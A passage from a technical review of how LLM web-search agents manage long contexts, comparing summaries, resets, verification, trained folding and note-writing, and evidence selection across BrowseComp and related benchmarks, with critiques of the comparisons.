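If these methods work mainly by allowing more searches, they should help less when a question needs far more searches than the budget allows. *LoHoSearch* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to build such questions from the links between 7.6 million Wikipedia entries. The program picks clues that each fit many entries, so that only the full combination identifies the answer. One question describes a comedy performer only through unnamed bands, festivals and a podcast. Human reviewers checked the 544 questions that remained after automatic filtering.

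The test of context management used DeepSeek V4 Flash. Summaries or full resets took effect when the context reached 80% of a 200,000-token window. In some runs, a verification step also checked whether the agent's answer met every condition before the agent could submit it. Accuracy in percent was as follows:

| Method | BrowseComp | LoHoSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 58.84 | 10.02 |
| Summary | 63.90 | 11.31 |
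| Full reset | 67.10 | 12.41 |
| Summary and verification | 67.81 | 15.35 |
| Full reset and verification | 72.87 | 16.82 |

The best combination added 14.0 points on BrowseComp but only 6.8 on LoHoSearch, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign of fundamental limits in current methods. The relative gain was larger on LoHoSearch, however, at 68% compared with 24%. The combination removed about a third of the errors on BrowseComp and under 8% of those on LoHoSearch, which is a better measure of what remains.

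Verification contributed 4.4 of the 6.8 points on LoHoSearch. Summaries and resets may have contributed so little because they were triggered late. If DeepSeek V4 Flash gives up as early as the models that Xia and colleagues tested, many of its runs would end long before the context reached 160,000 tokens. Verification can catch an unsupported answer at any context length. Zhao and colleagues didn't test verification with the full history, so its separate effect is unknown.

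The low scores also partly reflect how the questions were selected. The filtering removed questions that an agent using the related model DeepSeek-V3.2 answered correctly in several attempts. For 29% of the remaining questions, reviewers found no alternative answer but couldn't rule one out. Still, the strongest model tested, GPT-5.5, reached only 34.74%.

Independent runs helped more here but used much more compute. With 16 runs per question, at least one run was right for 38.3% of the questions, and the answer with the highest stated confidence was right for 24.6%. Zhao and colleagues don't compare independent runs with context management using equal compute.

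### Adding less in the first place

A search agent's history also stays shorter if each tool call adds less text. *Lost in the Maze* (Yen, Lee and colleagues, 2025; accepted at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026) introduces SLIM, an agent designed this way. Its searches return only titles, web addresses and snippets. When it opens a page, it gets only the section that best matches its query. It also replaces its history with a summary every 50 turns.

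On 300 BrowseComp questions with OpenAI's o3, SLIM scored 56.0%, using 76 tool calls and $1.25 per question. Search-o1, an older agent that opens and summarises every result of each search, scored 48.3% at a similar cost ($1.43) with 306 calls. It needed 457 calls and $2.47 to reach 55.7%. A simple agent that put the full text of every result into its context scored 7.0%, mostly because it ran out of context space.

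Summaries can't explain most of SLIM's advantage. With a limit of 50 turns, SLIM never reached its first summary but still scored 44.7% at $0.56 per question, compared with 40.0% at $0.80 for Search-o1. Raising SLIM's limit to 150 turns added another 11.3 points, but allowed both summaries and more searches.

SLIM still gave up often, declining to answer in 27.7% of runs, compared with 4.3% for Search-o1 at similar cost. In 30.7% of SLIM's runs, the right answer had appeared in a tool result but the agent didn't use it. By contrast, Xia and colleagues' agents had almost no inconclusive failures when they summarised. SLIM summarised only every 50 turns, which may have been too late to prevent many agents from giving up, though the two studies also used different models and question samples.

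### What developers report

Companies that build models have reported large gains from context management, usually with much bigger budgets than 100 turns. These are the developers' own BrowseComp results, in percent:

| Model | Full history | Summary | Full reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.4 | 60.2 | 67.6 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 49.5 | 57.0 | 66.0 |
| QuarkMedSearch | 47.0 | – | 57.6 |

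According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the software shortened the history when the context reached 80% of the window. Runs with summaries averaged 364 steps, and the report calls them relatively inefficient. The full reset, which the report compares to an Anthropic tool that opens a new context, did about as well as running several independent searches and keeping the shortest, but took far fewer steps. Feng and colleagues got lower scores for the same model on their 200 questions, but the methods ranked in the same order, with 43.5% for the full history, 48.5% for summaries and 58.0% for resets.

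The order isn't universal. Yen and colleagues found that summaries did substantially better than resets on BrowseComp with another model, GLM-4.7 Flash.

On a sample of 200 questions, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) found that accuracy rose with the number of steps the agent took. The agent averaged 86 steps with the full history, 131 with summaries and 302 with resets. A team of agents working in parallel took still more steps and scored highest. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), a report on a medical search agent, suggests why starting over can help. It observes that a context often overflows because the agent chose a poor search plan early on, and a reset lets it choose another.

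Combining methods can also help. *GLM-5* reports that accuracy rose from 62.0% to 75.9% when the software kept only the last five observations and also reset the context at a length limit. This combination beat resets alone at every budget tested.

Anthropic's figures from June 2026 compare single agents with teams, which divide a search among several contexts. In a table compiled by R&D World (2026), Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on BrowseComp as a single agent and 93.3% as a team, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% and 88.5%. A team can also run more searches, so these gains of 4 to 5 points may not come entirely from the separate contexts.

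## Training agents to manage their own context

Most of the methods in the previous section follow fixed rules about when to summarise or delete. A developer can instead train a model to decide what to keep. *Escaping the Context Bottleneck* (2026) used a second model to filter a search agent's context and found that the filter helped only after training. The agent succeeded on 32.7% of tasks with its full context. With a 7-billion-parameter model as the filter, it succeeded on 30.4% before the filter was trained with reinforcement learning and 34.9% afterwards.

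The 30.4% and 34.9% results differ only in the filter's training. Most other results are harder to interpret because a new system usually manages its context differently, has had extra training and can make more searches than the systems it is compared with.

### Folding finished steps

In *AgentFold*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to rewrite its history at every step. (AgentFold is a different system from FoldAgent.) The model's context holds the question, the tool descriptions, a list of summaries of earlier steps and the latest step in full. Before each new tool call, the model either gives the latest step its own short summary or merges it with earlier summaries into one. In one run, the agent spent steps 6 to 16 on an approach that failed, then merged all eleven steps into one conclusion and switched to different queries.

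The separate summaries are there to protect details. If an agent re-summarises its whole history at every step, an early detail has to survive every rewrite. When each rewrite loses it with probability $\epsilon$, the chance that it survives $n$ rewrites is

$$P(\text{survives}) = (1 - \epsilon)^n$$

Assuming each rewrite has a 1% chance of losing the detail, it has a 36.6% chance of surviving 100 steps and a 0.66% chance of surviving 500. A detail in its own summary avoids most of these rewrites. Ye and colleagues didn't measure the real loss rate.

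AgentFold's context grew from about 3,500 tokens to 7,000 over 100 turns, 92% shorter than a full history. It scored 36.2% on BrowseComp with a limit of 100 tool calls. More than 20% of runs reached that limit before finishing, and accuracy kept rising as the limit was extended to 256, so part of the benefit of folding is that it leaves room for more searching. Ye and colleagues don't report what the same model would score after similar training with its full history, so it isn't clear how much of the 36.2% is due to folding.

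### LongSeeker's five operations

AgentFold can only fold a stretch of history that ends with the latest step. In *LongSeeker*, Lu, Ye and colleagues (2026) built an agent that can also change earlier parts of the history. At each step, the model writes its reasoning, its context operations and its next tool call in one output. The software applies the operations before it adds the new result.

In one run, the agent has to name the first prime minister of a landlocked country with two landlocked neighbours. The country's literacy rate rose by 1.16% between 2014 and 2022, and one of its chameleon species is named after the person who collected the holotype, the specimen that defines the species. The table shows the five operations and how the agent had used them by step 16:

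| Operation | Effect on the history | In this run |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | Leaves it unchanged | – |
| Compress | Replaces any unbroken series of steps with a summary | Steps 7 to 13 became a paragraph listing 11 African countries to check |
| Rollback | Removes everything from a chosen step onwards and adds a note explaining why | A note that Uganda's literacy rate had risen by 12.08%, far too much |
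| Snippet | Keeps an exact passage from a tool result and removes the rest | Two search results, one about Marshall's pygmy chameleon |
| Delete | Removes a whole step | Step 14 |

Lu and colleagues prove that these operations can turn any history into any other. The proof takes one line, because Compress can replace the entire history with any text. It doesn't show that a trained model will write the right text. Snippet has a more useful guarantee because the software copies the passage, so the model can't alter a name or a number. But the trained agent used Snippet and Delete less often than the other operations.

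To create training examples, Lu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 work through 9,000 English and 1,000 Chinese questions using the five operations. They kept runs that followed the required format, apparently whether or not the answer was right. They then trained Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model, to reproduce these runs.

LongSeeker scored 61.5% on a sample of 200 BrowseComp questions, and its context levelled off below 15,000 tokens even in runs of 300 steps. The score is 25 points higher than AgentFold's, but LongSeeker was allowed 300 tool calls and AgentFold only 100. On BrowseComp, LongSeeker also used ordinary full resets, with up to five rounds per question. It was trained on the runs of a model more than 20 times its size, so it may have learned to search better as well as to manage its context better.

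OpenSeeker is a closer comparison because it is the same size and comes from the project that supplied LongSeeker's training questions. Without context management, it scored 29.5% on BrowseComp, 32 points below LongSeeker. On xbench, where LongSeeker had no full resets, the gap was 4 points (74.0% against 78.0%). But the xbench questions are easier and leave less room for improvement.

The best evidence for the operations themselves comes from DeepSeek-V3.2, which Lu and colleagues tested without further training. With the same step budget, the model scored higher using the five operations than using summaries or full resets, so neither training nor extra steps can explain the difference. Lu and colleagues didn't remove the operations one at a time, so Compress alone might have done as well as all five.

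### Resetting with a note

Ma, Aster and colleagues (2026), in *TRAVERSE*, trained an agent to clear its entire context and continue from a note. After each tool call, the software displays how many tokens and turns remain, and the agent may reset whenever it chooses. Let $q$ be the question, $h_k$ the history since the last reset and $m_k$ the previous note. The model writes a new note, and the next segment of the run starts with only the question and that note:

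$$m_{k+1} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, h_k, m_k), \qquad c_{k+1} = q \oplus m_{k+1}$$

In one successful run, the agent was looking for a Japanese baseball player and had assumed he was on the Rakuten Eagles' current roster. After repeated failures, it wrote, "I'm running in circles." In its note, it recorded that the assumption had failed and that the player might be a former team member. After the reset, it searched past rosters and found Hiroaki Yamamoto.

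Ma and colleagues compared these resets with automatic ones on 185 BrowseComp questions. In the automatic version, the same model summarised the history when the context was 90% full.

| | Agent decides | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 65.2 | 55.0 |
| Median context at first reset (tokens) | 67,500 | 231,400 |
| Average turns per run | 217.7 | 112.2 |

Ma and colleagues credit the agent's freedom to choose when to reset. But the agent also reset much earlier than the automatic rule did and took almost twice as many turns. The average automatic run lasted 112 turns, while the typical first automatic reset came at turn 217, so many of the automatic runs probably ended before a reset. A fixed rule that resets at 67,500 tokens would be a fairer test. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, fixed rules with early triggers also led to longer searches and higher accuracy.

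Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.2% while reducing the number of turns, so more searching can't explain the gain. Training was difficult because each reset splits a run into segments, which makes it harder to assign rewards. The obvious method, rewarding every segment when the final answer is right, rewards segments full of mistakes if the agent later recovers. It also gives more weight to runs with many resets. If one of eight runs has five segments and the others have one each, that run supplies 5 of the 12 training samples.

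When Ma and colleagues trained this way, the agent almost stopped resetting and ran out of context, and its accuracy fell to 51.7%. Giving each run equal weight raised accuracy only to 57.8%, still below its starting level. They got their 65.2% by training on the last segment alone.

The last segment begins after the final reset, so the model never writes a successful note during it. The reward therefore never directly favours a good note over a bad one. The 4.8 points probably come mostly from better searching and better decisions about when to answer, although these could also affect how the model writes notes. *ContextPilot* (2026) reports a similar gain of 5.34 points on BrowseComp-Plus from applying reinforcement learning to a model that had already learned to manage its context from examples.

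On the full BrowseComp set, Traverse scored 72.8%, compared with 61.0% for the model it was built on. This version also had a full reset for when the context ran out and a verification stage, in which the agent searches again for evidence on each clue before submitting an answer. The 11.8-point gain therefore reflects several changes.

### When a wrong fact enters a summary

In AgentFold, LongSeeker and Traverse, the agent replaces evidence in its context with text it has written. A mistake in that text can remain in the context after the page that would have revealed it has been removed.

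LongSeeker's chameleon run shows how this could happen. The agent's summary of step 15 gives Zimbabwe's literacy rate as 88.7% in 2014 and 89.85% in 2022, without naming a source. The difference is 1.15 points, but the question says 1.16, and the agent guesses that rounding explains the mismatch. If the original page gave 88.69%, rounding in the summary caused the mismatch, but the agent can't check without finding the page again. In its next reasoning step, the agent attributes the figures to step 14, which it has deleted.

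Suppose these figures, which may well be right, came from a table with its rows mixed up. The same summary lists Uganda, Rwanda and Zambia as ruled out because their literacy rates rose too much. At step 30, the agent finds an official figure for Zimbabwe and corrects its notes. Nothing in the context connects the other three countries to the faulty table, so Rwanda stays ruled out even if it is the answer. An agent with its full history could still make this mistake, but it would be able to reread the table.

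The survival formula applies to distortion as well as loss. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of distorting a fact, the chance that the fact is still intact after 100 rewrites is again 36.6%. A distorted fact is probably worse than a missing one, because the agent has no reason to look it up again. Keeping a fact in a separate summary, as AgentFold does, prevents repeated rewriting but also preserves any errors in that summary.

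Some of the operations offer partial protection. In the chameleon run, the passage the agent kept with Snippet still has its Wikipedia title, so the agent could find the page again. Traverse's verification stage could catch a wrong answer that came from a bad note, because it looks for new evidence on every clue. It could restore a correct candidate that the agent had ruled out only by rejecting the wrong answer and sending the agent back to search. None of the three teams measured how often such errors occur.

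### Selecting original passages

An agent that keeps original text can't distort it, though it can still keep the wrong parts. *QRAE* (Tan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) selects whole search snippets and keeps them unchanged. New snippets go into a cache outside the context. The software then runs the agent's own model over a small batch of them twice, with and without the query, and records how much more attention each token receives when the query is present. It measures attention in only a few heads, which Tan and colleagues chose because they attended strongly to the answers in 100 sample questions.

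A snippet $d$ scores highly if the extra attention is spread over many of its tokens:

$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H} \frac{-\sum_{u \in d} p_h(u) \log p_h(u)}{\log |d|}$$

Here $H$ is the set of chosen heads, $|d|$ is the number of tokens in the snippet, and $p_h(u)$ is token $u$'s share of the snippet's extra attention. The score is 0 if all the extra attention falls on one token, and $\log 4 / \log 16 = 0.5$ if it is spread evenly over 4 of 16 tokens. The reasoning is that real evidence usually involves several details, such as a name, a relation and a date, whereas a chance match concentrates the extra attention on one token.

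After each round of scoring, the software moves half a batch's worth of snippets into the context, where they stay for the rest of the run. The others remain in the cache and can still enter later.

Tan and colleagues didn't train the agent, so training can't explain their results. Across six tests, accuracy rose by an average of 2.35 points, while time fell by about 30% and token use by about 45%. Nearly all of the accuracy gain came from a 7-billion-parameter model. Selection barely changed accuracy for two larger models on BrowseComp-Plus. The 30-billion-parameter model went from 53.2% to 53.0%, and the 92-billion-parameter model went from 54.9% to 55.3%. Selection cut their token use by 27% and 39%, respectively.

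The study also compared selection with ACON, a method that has a language model rewrite the history. Selection did better in all six tests, by 1.8 to 5.2 points. In four of them, ACON scored lower than using the full history, unlike the summaries Xia and colleagues tested. The benefit of rewriting therefore seems to depend a lot on the agent and the method.

Without the cache, when the software filtered each search separately and discarded the rest, the small model's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 17.2% to 14.9%, not far above the 13.8% it got with no filtering. As the Hawaii example showed, a document may matter only because of the next query it makes possible, and a filter that decides immediately can't recover a document it has already discarded.

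*CarryOn* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets the selection change at every step. The software stores the full history in an archive and splits each tool result into small units, such as individual records. Each unit keeps its original wording and a link to the step it came from. A model with 0.6 billion parameters ranks the units by relevance and predicts which ones the next action will use. The agent sees the selected units, the most recent step and a very short progress note, which the agent itself updates.

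In 40.2% of runs, CarryOn brought back evidence that it had left out for at least one step. In one payment task, a card record returned to the context when the agent needed its details to add the card and top up a balance. We can't tell from this figure how often the returned evidence was useful, because a unit ranked near the cutoff set by the size limit may drop out and return after a slight change in rank. The returns do suggest that permanent deletion would often remove evidence that the selector later ranks highly.

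CarryOn completed 75.7% of tasks on average, compared with 62.4% when agents kept the full history. Its agents made about as many model calls and 10% fewer tool calls, so the gain doesn't come from longer runs. However, the tasks involved phone apps, office work and customer support, and none required searching the web. Exact account numbers and file paths matter more in such tasks than in most research questions.

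A breakdown for Claude Sonnet 5 on 168 of the app tasks shows how little of the gain depends on the trained selector:

| Version | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Full history | 43.5 |
| CarryOn | 79.8 |
| CarryOn with the most recent units instead of the trained selector | 76.2 |
| CarryOn without the progress note | 66.1 |

Replacing the trained selector with a simple preference for recent units lowered the score by 3.6 points, or six tasks in a single run. Removing the progress note lowered it by 13.7 points. Most of the 36-point improvement over using the full history therefore comes from a shorter context and a good note.

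The links to original steps would let the agent go back to the faulty literacy table, but they don't record which conclusions the agent drew from it. Li and colleagues mention another approach, *ContextWeaver*, that connects past steps to the earlier information they rely on. In principle, these connections would let an agent find and reconsider the exclusion of Rwanda as well.

### Cleaning results before they enter

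A separate model can also remove irrelevant text before the agent sees it. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Context Interference for Reliable and Efficient Search Agents*, found that the most recently retrieved documents cause most of the interference in an agent's context. They trained a "refiner" model to clean the context during the search. Using the refiner during the agent's reinforcement learning made the agent more reliable and more efficient.

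Observation masking hides old documents and leaves the latest ones untouched, yet it usually helped in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. The two findings are compatible. Models attend far more to recent results than to old ones, so a distractor is probably most harmful when it has just arrived. Old results can still do harm because there are many of them and they take up space. An agent could use a refiner for new results and masking for old ones.

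A small test in *InfoFlow* (2025) suggests that cleaning also helps when contexts are short. Adding a 3-billion-parameter refiner to an agent of the same size raised its success rate by 5.0 points and shortened its context from 2,372 tokens to 1,310. Even the longer context is far too short for overflow to be the problem, so the gain more likely comes from removing distractors or from the second model's help in reading them.

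*RECON* (2025) trains an agent from the start to search while seeing only summaries of its search results. A summarising model condenses each set of results and doesn't change during this training, which keeps the agent's input consistent. But the summariser's mistakes enter the context as if they were search results, and the agent has no original text to check them against.

### Training on realistic distractors

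Another option is to leave the clutter in place and train the model to cope with it. In *LongTraceRL*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made training material from a search agent's failed leads. They generated questions that require eight linked facts from Wikipedia and had an agent attempt each one five times. From a successful run, they collected the documents the agent had opened but not cited, which presumably looked useful at first. They mixed these with the gold documents, added unopened search results until the text reached 128,000 tokens, and shuffled everything.

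The model then had to answer each question from the supplied documents, without searching. Its reward depended on the answer and on whether its response mentioned the names along the chain of facts:

$$r = \begin{cases} 0.7 + 0.3\,r_{\text{names}} & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $r_{\text{names}}$ is the share of the names that the response mentions, divided by the highest share among eight responses to the same question. A right answer reached by guessing therefore earns less than one that goes through every step.

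Lin and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 2,815 such questions and varied only the distractors. The table gives its average score over five tests with long documents, along with the share of distractors that mention a name from the chain:

| Distractors in training | Average score | Distractors with a relevant name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.3 | – |
| Random documents | 55.7 | 1.4 |
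| Results of one search | 56.7 | 15.0 |
| Random mix from the agent's search | 57.4 | 42.2 |
| Opened but uncited documents first | 59.0 | 50.0 |

Training with more confusing distractors worked better, much as it did for the small models that Amiraz and colleagues trained on short passages. Random documents raised the score by 2.4 points, and realistic distractors raised it by 5.7. But when Lin and colleagues used realistic distractors and rewarded only right answers, without the reward for names, the score was 53.7, barely above the untrained model's.

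The advantage also shrank in a larger model with 30 billion parameters. The full method scored 63.7, compared with 63.3 for each of two older training sets that didn't use an agent's search history. Lin and colleagues saved a version of each model every 20 training steps and reported the best one, so a difference of 0.4 points could easily be due to chance.
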